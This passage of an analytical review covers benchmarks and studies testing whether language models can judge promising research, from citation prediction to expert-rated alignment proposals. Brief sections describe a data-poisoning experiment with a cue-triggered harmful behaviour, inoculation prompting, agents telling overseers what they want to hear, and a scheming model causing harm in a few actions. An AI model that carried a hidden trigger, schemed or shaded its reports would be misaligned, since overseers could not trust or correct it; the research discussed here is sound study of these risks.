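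Frontier models did poorly in large part because they rated pitches too leniently. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 percent of pitches in a single tier. When asked only which of two pitches came from the better journal, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7 percent of the time, compared with 84.3 percent for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1. So frontier models already ranked pitches fairly well, and fine-tuning largely taught models where the field sets the boundaries between tiers.

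The lines between tiers move over time. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 percent on the 2025 test, while the same model trained on recent papers scored 58.3 percent. The older version predicted the top tier about 50 percent too often, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards. A delay of only five years between the training decisions and the test was enough to lower the score.

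The fine-tuned models may be relying on surface cues. Gong and colleagues argue that they can't be, because models without fine-tuning stayed close to chance, but fine-tuning is what would teach a model the cues. If the top management journals seldom print studies of small family firms, for example, a fine-tuned model could put every such study in a low tier without judging its idea. Comparing pitches on the same narrow topic from journals in different tiers would be a better check. The experts may also have been at a disadvantage, because editors don't normally judge a paper without seeing its methods or results.

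### Predicting what a field will publish

Another approach skips the verdict on individual papers and asks whether a model can propose what researchers go on to do. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, give a model a research question and up to five earlier papers, and the model writes a proposal. A search then finds the ten most similar papers from the following year's machine-learning conferences, and a language model rates how closely the proposal matches each one. The proposal's score is the highest of the ten ratings:

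future alignment = max over the retrieved papers of similarity(proposal, paper)

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on proposals reconstructed from 2,823 papers published in 2024, with reasoning that leads from gaps in earlier work to a method and then an experimental plan. On questions from 2025, a 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100. Graduate students with reviewing experience then compared its proposals with ones derived from real papers, and each side won 25 of 60 comparisons, with ten ties. They also had a coding agent carry out two of the proposals. One, a new prompting method, raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by about 4 percent, but two chosen examples don't show how often the proposals would work.

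The test's main weakness is that it takes the research question from the paper the model has to predict, so the model doesn't have to make the strategic decision about which question is worth a year's work. Without fine-tuning, the 14B model scored 62.6 when given only the question and 51.3 when given only the earlier papers.

Ajith and colleagues give their models a little less information. The models get the papers that most influenced a future paper, but not its question, and must write its title and abstract. On a similarity scale from 1 to 10, GPT-5 scored 5.64, while submitting one of the influential papers scored 4.31. An agent that could search all the earlier literature scored 5.86. Telling GPT-5 how many citations the future paper would receive made its predictions worse, so it apparently could not usefully predict what a highly cited paper based on the same earlier papers would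 look like.

IdeaTaste, the benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, gives agents the fewest hints. They receive a description of a research area and can search its literature up to the end of 2025. Agents running on six models, and guided in four different ways, wrote more than 90,000 proposals across four areas. Another model broke each proposal and each 2026 paper into parts such as the problem, the motivation and the approach, then checked which parts matched, giving rarer matches more weight. As a human baseline, Zhong and colleagues measured how well each 2026 paper matched the other 2026 papers. The agents reached 18 percent of this baseline on ideas and 26 percent on the choice of papers to cite.

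The comparison favors the humans somewhat. An author writing in June 2026 could read papers from January, but the agents couldn't. Most agent populations also contained only 300 proposals, fewer than the human papers in any area, though expanding them to up to 17 times that size helped only a little.

Agents matched the field's problems far more often than its solutions. For example, one human paper addresses the time spent loading parts of a very large network into memory by retraining the network to reuse the parts it has just loaded. An agent proposed predicting which parts the network would need and fetching them early. The proposal gets no credit for its approach, although it might work just as well. Human papers also agree with each other more often on problems than on approaches, because an approach is more specific.

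To check whether unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers rate 192 proposals and papers without knowing their source. Proposals with no human counterpart scored 47 out of 100 for expected success, matched proposals scored 54, and human papers scored about 71. This suggests that matching carries some information about quality, but the comparison between models suggests otherwise. The first column of the table below gives each model's idea-matching score, averaged over the four areas, when agents could read one another's proposals. The second gives the reviewers' overall rating.

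| Source of the ideas | Idea matching | Overall rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers from 2026 | 12.3% | 49.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 46.9 |

Models with higher matching scores got lower ratings, almost without exception. The ratings are rough, because reviewers saw only 16 proposals from each model and correctly suspected AI authorship for 86 percent of the proposals. But Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, had the highest matching score and by far the worst rating, perhaps because vague proposals are easier to match. Anyone who trained models to maximize the matching score could end up preferring the model that reviewers rated worst.

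### How much reviewers agree

These answer keys all depend on somebody's judgment, and two conference experiments have measured how repeatable that judgment is. In 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, secretly sent 10 percent of its submissions to two committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 percent. If the committees had decided at random with the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed about 35.1 percent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An experiment in 2014 had found nearly the same level of disagreement.

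How this affects training depends on how one builds the pairs. If one accepted and one rejected paper both went to new committees, then at the 2021 rates, only the originally accepted paper would be accepted in 42 percent of cases, and only the originally rejected one in 8 percent. In the remaining half, both papers would get the same decision. So when the new decisions separate the two papers, they reverse the original order about 15 percent of the time. The original decisions are as noisy as the new ones, so errors in either set can cause a reversal. If each set puts such a pair in the wrong order with probability e, independently of the other, the two sets disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). This equals 15 percent when e is about 8 percent, so a perfect judge would score about 92 percent when the original decisions are the answer key.

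The two committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding. They picked 29 and 25 papers for talks and other special recognition, and only three were on both lists. A model trained to recognize outstanding work would therefore be learning from the least repeatable labels. More careful reviewing might not fix this, because Beygelzimer and colleagues also report that co-authors who ranked the papers they had written together disagreed about a third of the time.

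*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) checked whether the 2014 papers' review scores had predicted their citations seven years later. Later papers, including *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) and *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), did the same with larger and newer samples.

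| Papers | Correlation of review scores with citations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, 414 accepted | 0.05 | Cortes and Lawrence |
| NeurIPS 2014, 680 rejected | 0.22 | Cortes and Lawrence |
| NeurIPS 2021–2023, accepted | 0.09–0.10 | *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* |
| ICLR, 4,920 accepted | 0.15 | *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* |
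| ICLR sample, accepted and rejected | 0.57 | *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* |

The last figure is unusually high, partly because it includes rejected papers. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and this narrower range tends to lower the correlation. But the correlation was still above 0.4 among accepted papers alone, while an earlier study of ICLR 2020, cited in the same paper, found 0.17.

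Random disagreement between reviewers can't fully explain the low correlations with citations. The two 2021 committees' average scores correlated at about 0.58. If citations perfectly reflected the quality both committees were trying to measure, one committee's scores would correlate with citations at about √0.58, or 0.76. The narrow range of scores among accepted papers lowers this ceiling, but hardly to 0.1, so reviewers and citing authors must be responding to different qualities. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) finds no relationship between ICLR scores and another measure of influence, how disruptive a paper turned out to be. Rejected papers were slightly more likely than accepted ones to be among the most disruptive tenth.

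That makes one of Tong and colleagues' results surprising. Their citation judge picked the paper with the higher ICLR review score in 88.5 percent of 611 pairs, a higher accuracy than it reached on citations. The pairs may have been easy, but the judge may also have learned to recognize something that reviewers and citing authors both reward, such as a clear abstract, which doesn't help in deciding which experiment to run. In the 2014 data, reviewers' confidence predicted citations better than their quality scores did (0.25 against 0.05), and Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers.

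Authors' rankings of their own papers may predict citations better than review scores do. At another conference, ICML 2023, authors with several submissions ranked them by quality. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, found that authors' top-ranked papers received about twice as many citations over 16 months as their bottom-ranked ones. Review scores were less effective at separating the same authors' more-cited papers from their less-cited ones. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were some author's first choice. The conference had rejected seven of the 22, including four of those first choices.

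This is evidence that people can predict how research will be received, at least for work they know intimately. It also suggests a source of labels that is available as soon as the paper is. Authors' preferences could themselves cause part of the effect, because authors may give more talks about their favorites or follow them up first. Su and colleagues checked that self-citations and early preprints don't explain the effect.

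### Papers that wait decades for recognition

Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists took little notice until 1900. Bibliometricians call such papers "sleeping beauties". A label based on citations in the first two years, or even the first thirty, would mark Mendel's paper as a failure.

Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected citations over all future years, but their test on new papers can't measure that. They counted citations in July 2026 for papers from 2025, so each paper had been out for 7 to 19 months. They acknowledge that some papers get few citations at first and become influential much later. This problem is somewhat smaller for the older papers in their training data, which have had longer to be discovered.

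Waiting for better labels makes the training data older. A judge trained on outcomes measured 34 years after publication, which is how long Mendel's paper waited for recognition, could use no paper newer than 1992. Gong and colleagues' results suggest that a judge trained on decisions even five years old would learn outdated standards.

Slow starters are also nearly impossible to use in a backtest. The test would ask a model to pick the eventual winner from pairs in which one paper was behind after two years and far ahead after twenty, and any paper old enough to qualify is old enough for the model to have read about its success. Avoiding this would require a model trained only on text from before the papers became famous. Luo and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers to rule out leakage, so the method exists, but a model restricted to old text would have much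 less to learn from than a current one.

Slow recognition does more damage than random noise because it probably affects some kinds of work more than others. A paper that opens a new subject has to wait for people to start working on it, whereas a paper that improves a popular method already has an audience. If short-term labels regularly undervalue papers that open new subjects, more data will only increase a judge's confidence that such work isn't worth doing.

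### Fame, fashion and following the crowd

The usual objection to citations, that they measure how visible the authors are and how fashionable the topic is, is weaker than it sounds on the first point. Ajith and colleagues predicted citations with a rank correlation of 0.37 using only the authors' track records and how often others had cited the paper's references. The title and abstract alone gave 0.46. Adding the text of the references and the authors' earlier papers raised the correlation to 0.50, and including the track records as well raised it only to 0.51. Su and colleagues' comparison holds the author constant and still finds a twofold difference.

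Tong and colleagues answer the objection by comparing papers of the same age in the same subfield, which removes the advantage of being older or working in a bigger field. They also tested their judges on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same faculty member, and on 245 pairs with closely related topics. Training improved both of their Qwen3 judges by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these tests, so the judges learned more than whose papers to favor. Abstracts can still contain signs of a famous lab, such as experiments that few others could afford.

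Matching papers by subfield and date controls much less for fashion. Two papers from the same month can differ in whether hundreds of people are about to start working on their topic, and a judge that detects this will be right more often. In the example about training algorithms, the judge's considerations included relevance, broader research trends and "citation momentum", which are good reasons to use when predicting citations.

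Citations become a problem when the prediction serves as a reward. Suppose five groups are about to publish nearly the same method. A model that proposes it first may receive 300 citations, but the field would have had the method a month later anyway. An idea that nobody else would have had for ten years might receive 50. The first idea gets six times as many citations, although the second adds far more to what the field would have had without it.

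Rewarding a match with later papers makes this worse, because topics that more people work on produce more papers to match. If each future paper on a topic has a 2 percent chance of closely resembling a proposal, the chance of at least one match is 87 percent on a topic with 100 future papers and 10 percent on a topic with five. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score favors mainstream and incremental directions and can be unfair to original proposals.

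A simulation by Ajith and colleagues suggests where this could lead. They had GPT-5 write a year's worth of AI papers, day by day, with each new paper joining the literature that later ones could build on. The artificial papers were less varied than the real ones from the same year. They also became less novel as the year went on, because they increasingly resembled earlier artificial papers. Nobody had rewarded GPT-5 for popularity, so a model trained to seek it would presumably converge on similar papers faster. If many labs used such models, their predictions would also become self-fulfilling. Agents would concentrate on the topics the judge favored and cite one another's papers, and the next judge would be trained on those citations.

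One remedy would be to reward a paper only for doing better than others on the same narrow topic, so that joining a popular topic brings no reward. *TastyBench* comes close to measuring this, and the models could hardly rank its papers. The results on Tong and colleagues' topic-matched pairs are more encouraging, but there are only 245 pairs. A test with thousands of such pairs, small as well as large citation gaps, and descriptions without results would show how much of the 83 percent remains when topic popularity can't help with the prediction.

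## Expert judgment where no result arrives

A research proposal that nobody has carried out has no citations, journal or replication. Funders and supervisors still have to decide whether it is worth pursuing, and predictions can be scored against their opinions. This can test judgment on problems that no experiment will settle soon. But the score measures agreement with particular people, who may disagree with one another or agree on a wrong answer.

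### How TASTE turns opinions into labels

Baig and colleagues built TASTE from 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which questions could have led to those proposals, then wrote new proposals in response to them. One question is how to anticipate attacks that the designers of a safety test never thought of. The dataset has 45 questions with three proposals each.

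Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, four researchers to each question. An overall score of 1 meant a typical language-model idea, and 5 meant an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and each researcher revised their own scores. Baig and colleagues could use the scores of the other two researchers on the question as a check, because those two took no part in the pair's discussion.

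The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose from 53 to 68 percent, but this combines the effects of discussion and of keeping only strong-confidence judgments. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Among strong-confidence judgments, agreement rose by 9 points, but with 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, that is barely more than one standard error. Discussion may help mainly by showing researchers which of their opinions they shouldn't trust. Averaging two partners' early scores gave 57 percent agreement, which Baig and colleagues take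 as a sign that discussion adds information.

They then kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Because the scores use a common scale, the two proposals could come from different questions. The larger gap raised agreement from 68 to 83 percent for proposals on the same question and from 64 to 79 percent for proposals on different ones. After they capped how often a proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained.

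Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers agree with these labels 77 percent of the time. For many pairs, no second researcher had scored both proposals, so they took one score for each proposal from people outside the original discussion and checked which was higher. Applying the cap in different ways gives estimates from 70 to 82 percent. Agreement was 83 percent on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

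This figure applies only to pairs that somebody found easy. The filters remove close decisions, such as a funder's choice between two good proposals, and on those the researchers agreed only slightly more often than chance. In a side study without discussion or confidence ratings, people preferred AI-written proposals to paraphrased human ones about half the time. Baig and colleagues attribute this mostly to noise rather than to equal quality, because the raters also agreed with one another only about half the time.

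The labels also come from few people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 and another supplied 27, so a model could do well by learning two people's preferences. When Baig and colleagues put examples of past ratings in the prompt, models often did something like this by checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. The examples helped only some models.

A model could in principle score higher than 77 percent. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, researchers make independent mistakes, and the person who supplied the label is at least as accurate as the people who checked it. Two researchers who are each right 87 percent of the time agree on 0.87² + 0.13², or 77 percent, of pairs. A model that always picked the better proposal would then match at least 87 percent of the labels. But the researchers could also agree on 77 percent of pairs because they share a mistaken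 belief, and a model would then have to reproduce their mistake to get a high score.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17 percent, one researcher had misread the proposal. Confusing text caused another 6 percent, and not knowing about earlier work caused 9 percent. More time and better writing could prevent many of these disagreements.

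Another 23 percent of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. Experiments could settle some of these, so a judge trained on outcomes might help. In 21 percent, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Experiments can't show how much novelty should count, and a judge trained on one group's preferences would adopt that group's answer.

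### How models did, and whether the comparison is fair

Of the 19 models tested, Fable 5 scored highest, at 60 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41 percent. Random guessing on 92 pairs usually scores between 40 and 60 percent, so most of these models are indistinguishable from guessers. Even Fable 5's score is weak evidence on its own, because the best of 19 independent guessers would reach 60 percent about four times in ten. Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning is more convincing. Its score rose from 48 to 60 percent when it compared two proposals and from 46 to 58 percent when it scored them one at a time, and no other model improved in both settings.

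Part of the gap arises because models often relied on how well a proposal answered its question, which the instructions said to ignore. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of pairs from different questions but only 31 percent of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

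Models may also have different priorities from the researchers. Baig and colleagues separately asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but almost none with the models' own preferences. So the models could apparently recognize a quality that the researchers valued, but gave it little weight. Training should change that weighting more easily than it could teach models to recognize novelty, although it is disputed whether the change would help with other research that is hard to check.

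In an online discussion of TASTE, a commenter objected that the researchers had agreed more often than chance only after talking to a colleague, while the models discussed nothing. One of TASTE's creators accepted both points and conceded that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. But the creator argued that varying the amount of reasoning was the more principled test, because a reasoning model should use its thinking time better than a script that imitates a conversation. The commenter still wanted to know whether debate between several models would close the gap, which nobody has tested on TASTE.

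Another commenter thought neither side had enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 reasoned only briefly and could not search the web. The reply to the first objection included a similar caveat, that each label came from two people spending less than an hour. These objections weaken the comparison between people and models more than they weaken the finding that most models were close to chance. The labels might also change if the researchers thought for longer.

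### More time and finished work

Evidence from another dataset suggests that a second look changes expert ratings. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains expert ratings of critiques of arguments that no experiment can settle. On a test set with extra raters, Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by a mean of 0.123. After she double-checked most of them, the difference fell to 0.077. If the final average is close to the truth, the noise floor for a model scored against her ratings alone is about the same size.

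The best models are beginning to approach expert performance on this dataset, so errors in the answer key are becoming a practical problem. Cooper could see the ratings of the best language-model judges while she double-checked her own. This may have helped her catch mistakes, but it may also have pulled her ratings towards the models', which would make the models look more expert than they are.

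Experts can also disagree about finished work. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of reports that AI systems had produced by carrying out research ideas. Two experts who read the same pair preferred the same report 58 percent of the time. A language-model judge agreed with an individual expert 68 percent of the time and with the majority of five experts on 8 of 10 pairs.

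We would expect a model to agree with experts more often than they agree with each other if the experts make random errors and the model follows their consensus. If each expert independently sides with the consensus 70 percent of the time, two experts agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of pairs, and a judge that always gives the consensus answer agrees with each of them 70 percent of the time. The measured 68 percent is close to this limit, but with only ten pairs, its confidence interval runs from 54 to 80 percent.

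### An author's choice as the answer

Authors often recommend what to study next in their published papers, which provides another kind of expert opinion. Trehan and Chopra made 80 pairs of research directions from the recommendations in 19 machine-learning papers. A model reads a project's goal and main results, then chooses between a direction the authors recommended and one from a similar paper. In one example, a project on training agents to search the biomedical literature, the authors recommended giving the agents tools for following citations. The alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

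Eight models judged each pair in both orders, and an answer counted as a match only if the model picked the authors' choice both times. Independent guesses would match on 25 percent of pairs. The models matched on 45 to 67.5 percent, chose the alternative both times on 15 to 36.2 percent, and changed their answer with the order on the rest. On pairs where the model's choice stayed the same, Gemini 3 Pro, which matched most often overall, agreed with the authors 82 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, which matched least often.

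A high score here may not reflect taste. The recommended direction was closer in meaning to the project description in 64 of the 80 pairs. A program that always picked the closer text would therefore choose the recommended direction 80 percent of the time, more often than any of the models did, without assessing how promising either direction is.

Trehan and Chopra also ran a pilot in which ten people answered questions about 23 of the pairs. Excluding abstentions, the participants chose the authors' direction in 58 of 95 answers (61.1 percent). They saw each pair in only one order, so this figure isn't comparable with the models' scores. If a model gets half a point when its answer depends on the order, the eight models score between 55 and 76 percent on the full set. The participants were a mixed group with a median of three years' experience in machine learning, so the pilot is weak evidence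 about experts.

More fundamentally, an author's choice is a preference, and the alternative, a real recommendation from another paper, may be the better idea. Authors may recommend a direction because it suits their skills or because a reviewer asked for it, and they may keep their best idea to themselves. For these reasons, Trehan and Chopra report alignment with authors instead of accuracy. On 24 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently preferred the alternative. The models may share a bias on those pairs, or the authors may have chosen badly.

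### Completing a safety paper

The forum post on predicting safety papers took four recent AI safety papers, hid everything except each paper's main finding, and asked models to propose the missing experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether each proposal matched an experiment the researchers had actually run, ignoring whether it predicted the right result.

The share of hidden experiments that the models recovered depended more on the paper than on the model. For one paper, each of the eight hidden experiments was proposed by at least one model within a budget of 64 proposals. For another, the models together found only two of seven. This second paper showed that a model trained on a mix of ordinary recipes and poisonous fish recipes gives harmful answers mainly when a prompt mentions fish or the sea. The five experiments no model found concerned inoculation prompting, which means training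 a model with an instruction to behave badly so that it won't behave that way without the instruction.

The models' own suggestions for this paper were often sensible. GPT-5.5 proposed reversing the recipes so that only those without fish were poisonous, which would test whether the effect depends on the particular cue. The proposal got no credit because the paper didn't include that experiment. IdeaTaste has the same weakness.

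A budget of 64 proposals also makes this mostly a test of breadth, since a model can list many experiments without knowing which matter. A budget of four is closer to a test of taste. With four proposals, Opus 4.8 recovered an average of three hidden experiments on a paper about whether models notice that somebody else has written part of their answer, and 0.5 on the fish paper. Four papers and four attempts per condition are too few to rank models reliably.

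The date error in the post's claim about memorization exposed a weak method. The creators had asked models whether they recognized each paper, and two of the weaker models answered yes for one they were very unlikely to have seen. After the criticism, one of the creators suggested that these models had hallucinated, and tried asking for the authors' surnames instead. No model could name any for that paper. Some named four of the fish paper's five authors, but those four had written a well-known earlier paper on the same subject, so the models may have guessed. The critic recommended giving models the title and authors, asking for details of the results, and comparing their answers with those of a model trained before the paper appeared. The critic doubted that any of the models had memorized the papers, and was more worried about the small sample and whether the prompts had shown the models'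 full ability.

### Good designs for weaker questions

The tests above mostly give models the problem, but in SnyderBench, the political economy test by Hall and Myers, models also choose the question. Nineteen models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, each read summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder and then wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. Doctoral candidates and language models compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They made separate judgments about which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach us more about something important.

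GPT-4's designs won only 9 percent of these comparisons, while almost all leading models released since January 2026 won more often than they lost. Older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states differ in many other ways. The newer ones looked for natural experiments, in which similar people or places are treated differently because of some accident of law or timing. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, so part of the models' advantage may come from methods the whole field has learned since.

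The models' questions mostly lost to Snyder's. This result is hard to interpret because the human graders didn't consistently agree about the quality of the questions. If they had only disagreed at random, each side would have won about half the time, so something else must have favored Snyder. One possibility is selection, because a model's ordinary attempts were competing with the highly cited papers of a long career. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a question partly because a human asked it, but that doesn't fit well with blind grading unless the graders could guess which proposals came from a model.

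If experts really can't agree on which questions are better, their preferences can't teach a model to choose the better ones. Graders who know more about the subject, or have time to discuss it, might agree more often, as TASTE's researchers did on some pairs, but SnyderBench doesn't test this.

### Predicting what an expert will conclude

Careful expert judgment is slow, so another approach is to have forecasters predict it and check only some of the predictions. *Part 2: Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a trial with Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking claims in books. She chose ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution, plus one about the book's overall reliability. One claim was that Britain's legal climate favored industrialization more than continental Europe's did. Forecasters predicted how likely she would judge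 each claim to be true after about 45 minutes of research.

Van Nostrand then spent six hours researching eight claims drawn at random. The forecasters didn't know which ones she would draw, so they had a reason to work on all of them. The average forecast of 19 people, recruited through a forecasting mailing list and similar networks, got a logarithmic score of −0.5, roughly the score for giving a 70 percent chance to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates scored about −4, similar to giving a 5 percent chance to something that happens. A group of online crowdworkers did about as badly, though they put in less effort and worked under other disadvantages.

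This was a small exploration without proper controls. Van Nostrand also read the forecasters' sources before she reached her conclusions. The organizers had removed explicit predictions and opinions, but forecasters could still influence her verdict through the evidence they chose to mention. However, her conclusions remained highly consistent when she spent three more hours on each of two claims and rated the others again a week later.

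Random checking can be extended to many more questions. If the expert checks each question with probability q, the organizers can pay r/q for a good forecast on a checked question and nothing on the others:

average payment = q × (r/q) = r

If the expert checks eight of 100 questions, q is 0.08 and the reward for a checked question is 12.5 times r. Forecasters receive the same average reward per question as if the expert checked all 100, but the expert works for only six hours. Random sampling also avoids the problem of selective labels.

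The savings are in expert time, not necessarily in money. In the trial, the 19 forecasters cost 20 percent more per question than asking Van Nostrand directly, although a smaller group would have been cheaper and most of the benefit came from the first two predictions. Language models would presumably cost much less. Random checking can't provide more evidence about who forecasts well. If the questions have yes-or-no answers, eight checks measure a forecaster's accuracy with a standard error of up to 18 percentage points, whether there are ten questions or a thousand. A model that learns from the checks also has only eight labels.

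### Waiting five years for the verdict

Van Nostrand's verdicts reflected more reading, but nothing new had happened. In an online discussion about funding alignment research, a commenter proposed forecasting how much the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would like a piece of research if asked in five years. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has often complained that the field can't recognize good research unless he looks at it himself. Anyone who trusts MIRI would then fund the research with above-average forecasts.

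After five years, the judges might know whether others had built on the work or whether its central idea had failed. Even without a decisive experiment, they could use evidence that nobody has when the proposal is new. In another commenter's version, a prediction market would estimate how likely Yudkowsky and two other demanding researchers were to approve of each proposal, and the highest-rated proposals would get funding. The three would then evaluate a random subset, and the market would cancel all bets on the rest.

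Critics pointed out that most of MIRI's earlier researchers have left, so a forecaster would have to guess whose opinion will count in five years. One critic thought that feedback slower than a year was useless for learning, and suggested that grantmakers with more knowledge of the field practice on finished research instead. This would be a backtest, with the usual risk of leakage. The same critic thought a shortage of good proposals was a bigger obstacle than a shortage of judgment. The market's proposer replied that researchers would write more proposals to suit these judges if they could make money by doing so. That would help only if the judges are right, because otherwise the market would pay people to repeat the judges' mistakes.

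As with other noisy labels, an expert's random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. A forecaster who learns from enough verdicts can become more accurate than the expert if the mistakes are random. But if the expert consistently dislikes, say, theoretical work, the best prediction of the expert's verdict has to reflect that dislike, and more verdicts from the same expert would only make the forecaster better at reproducing it.

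High average accuracy can also hide errors on the cases that matter most. The organizers of the Van Nostrand trial gave the example of a venture capitalist who rejects 99 of 100 companies. A forecaster who always predicts rejection is right 99 percent of the time, but most of the profit may come from the one company the forecaster got wrong. Research may be similar, if a few unusual projects account for most of the progress.

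The organizers also suggested asking forecasters for two numbers, their prediction of the expert's verdict and their own opinion. A forecaster who predicts the expert well and still disagrees may know something the expert doesn't. A funder could ask the expert to look again at those cases, instead of using all the checks on a random sample.

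## Whether the skill would carry over to alignment research that is hard to check

The alternative to relying on expert opinion is to train a model on research that has results and hope that its judgment carries over to research that doesn't. That hope rests on five premises:

1. Past research contains enough results to train on.
2. Models can learn from those results.
3. A model that predicts results better also makes better choices about research.
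4. Its judgment stays good on questions that no result will settle.
5. It reports that judgment honestly.

Machine learning as a whole has plenty of recorded results, but alignment is a young field and has far fewer. Models can learn from recorded results, as GPT-4.1 did from published comparisons. There is less evidence that better predictions lead to better choices, although agents with a trained predictor did finish their tasks faster. Researchers disagree most about the last two premises.

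### Training agents to improve their beliefs

Josh Clymer's 2025 essay *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* proposes a way around the "garbage-in, garbage-out" worry. Graders would only need to recognize when an agent is improving its beliefs sensibly, even if their own opinions about the subject are wrong. Developers would give agents research questions and score how they respond to evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties. The questions would be ones on which graders have no strong views, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrollment, rather than whether guns should be legal. This is meant to avoid rewarding agents for agreeing with the graders. Developers would train several agents under slightly different conditions and let them research and debate a decision, such as whether to deploy a new model, before giving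 a joint answer.

This plan trains agents on people's judgments of their reasoning and tests them against outcomes. Developers could withhold all data from after 2020, then check whether the agents make superhuman forecasts and rediscover key results in major fields. They could also see how much of the alignment research from 2020 to 2025 the agents rediscover. But a model that had read nothing from those years would know almost nothing about modern language models, so a poor result might only reflect that lack of knowledge.

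Clymer argues that we should assume agents' abilities will eventually extend to complex tasks, because agents whose abilities don't are not yet catastrophically dangerous. This reasoning may not apply to research judgment. An AI that made rapid progress on measurable tasks could become dangerous while its judgment was still poor on alignment questions that can't be checked.

Clymer worries more about whether agents would report what they find. An agent could learn a lot about the minimum wage and then tell politicians what they want to hear, a natural result of training it to sound reasonable. The proposal therefore requires agents that already work in good faith and will keep doing so as the work gets harder. Clymer suggests that agents could monitor one another for drift, but a critic doubted that agents with somewhat unsettled goals would keep correcting each other in the direction their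 developers wanted.

### Rare feedback and subtle errors

In the comments on the essay, two alignment researchers, Jeremy Gillen and Ryan Greenblatt, disagreed about whether models could learn long tasks from little data. Gillen thought they probably couldn't, because AI progress had relied heavily on frequent intermediate feedback. Greenblatt thought that continued training during the work could make a model perform well on average by its developers' metrics, even if a scheming model could still do great harm in a few actions. Gillen replied that the metrics would not be good enough for research that matters, and that a model that performs well on average could still occasionally make serious mistakes.

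Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model trained only on whether a long attempt succeeded gets at most one bit of information from the whole attempt, which can be less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens on each task in one of its test suites. A pass-or-fail result on a project of that size would provide at most one bit per 16 million tokens.

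Outcome prediction makes much better use of the model's time, because somebody else has already done the project. The model can also gain up to one bit per project, but it only has to read a 2,000-token description and predict the result. Gillen's argument is therefore stronger against training agents on whole projects than against training judges on past projects, although a judge still needs many finished projects to learn from.

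More recent results partly support Greenblatt, since the best models on TasteVal now need less compute than experts to reach the same scores. But TasteVal gives a score after most experiments, so it does not show that models can learn from a single result at the end of a long project.

Greenblatt also distinguished between speeding up alignment research and handing it over to AI. Cheap, fast AIs that can do week-long machine-learning tasks but have no interesting ideas might speed up safety work by five to ten times. Gillen doubted that enough of the work consists of such tasks for that. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the speedup is 1/(1 − f), so a tenfold speedup requires AI to do 90 percent of the work.

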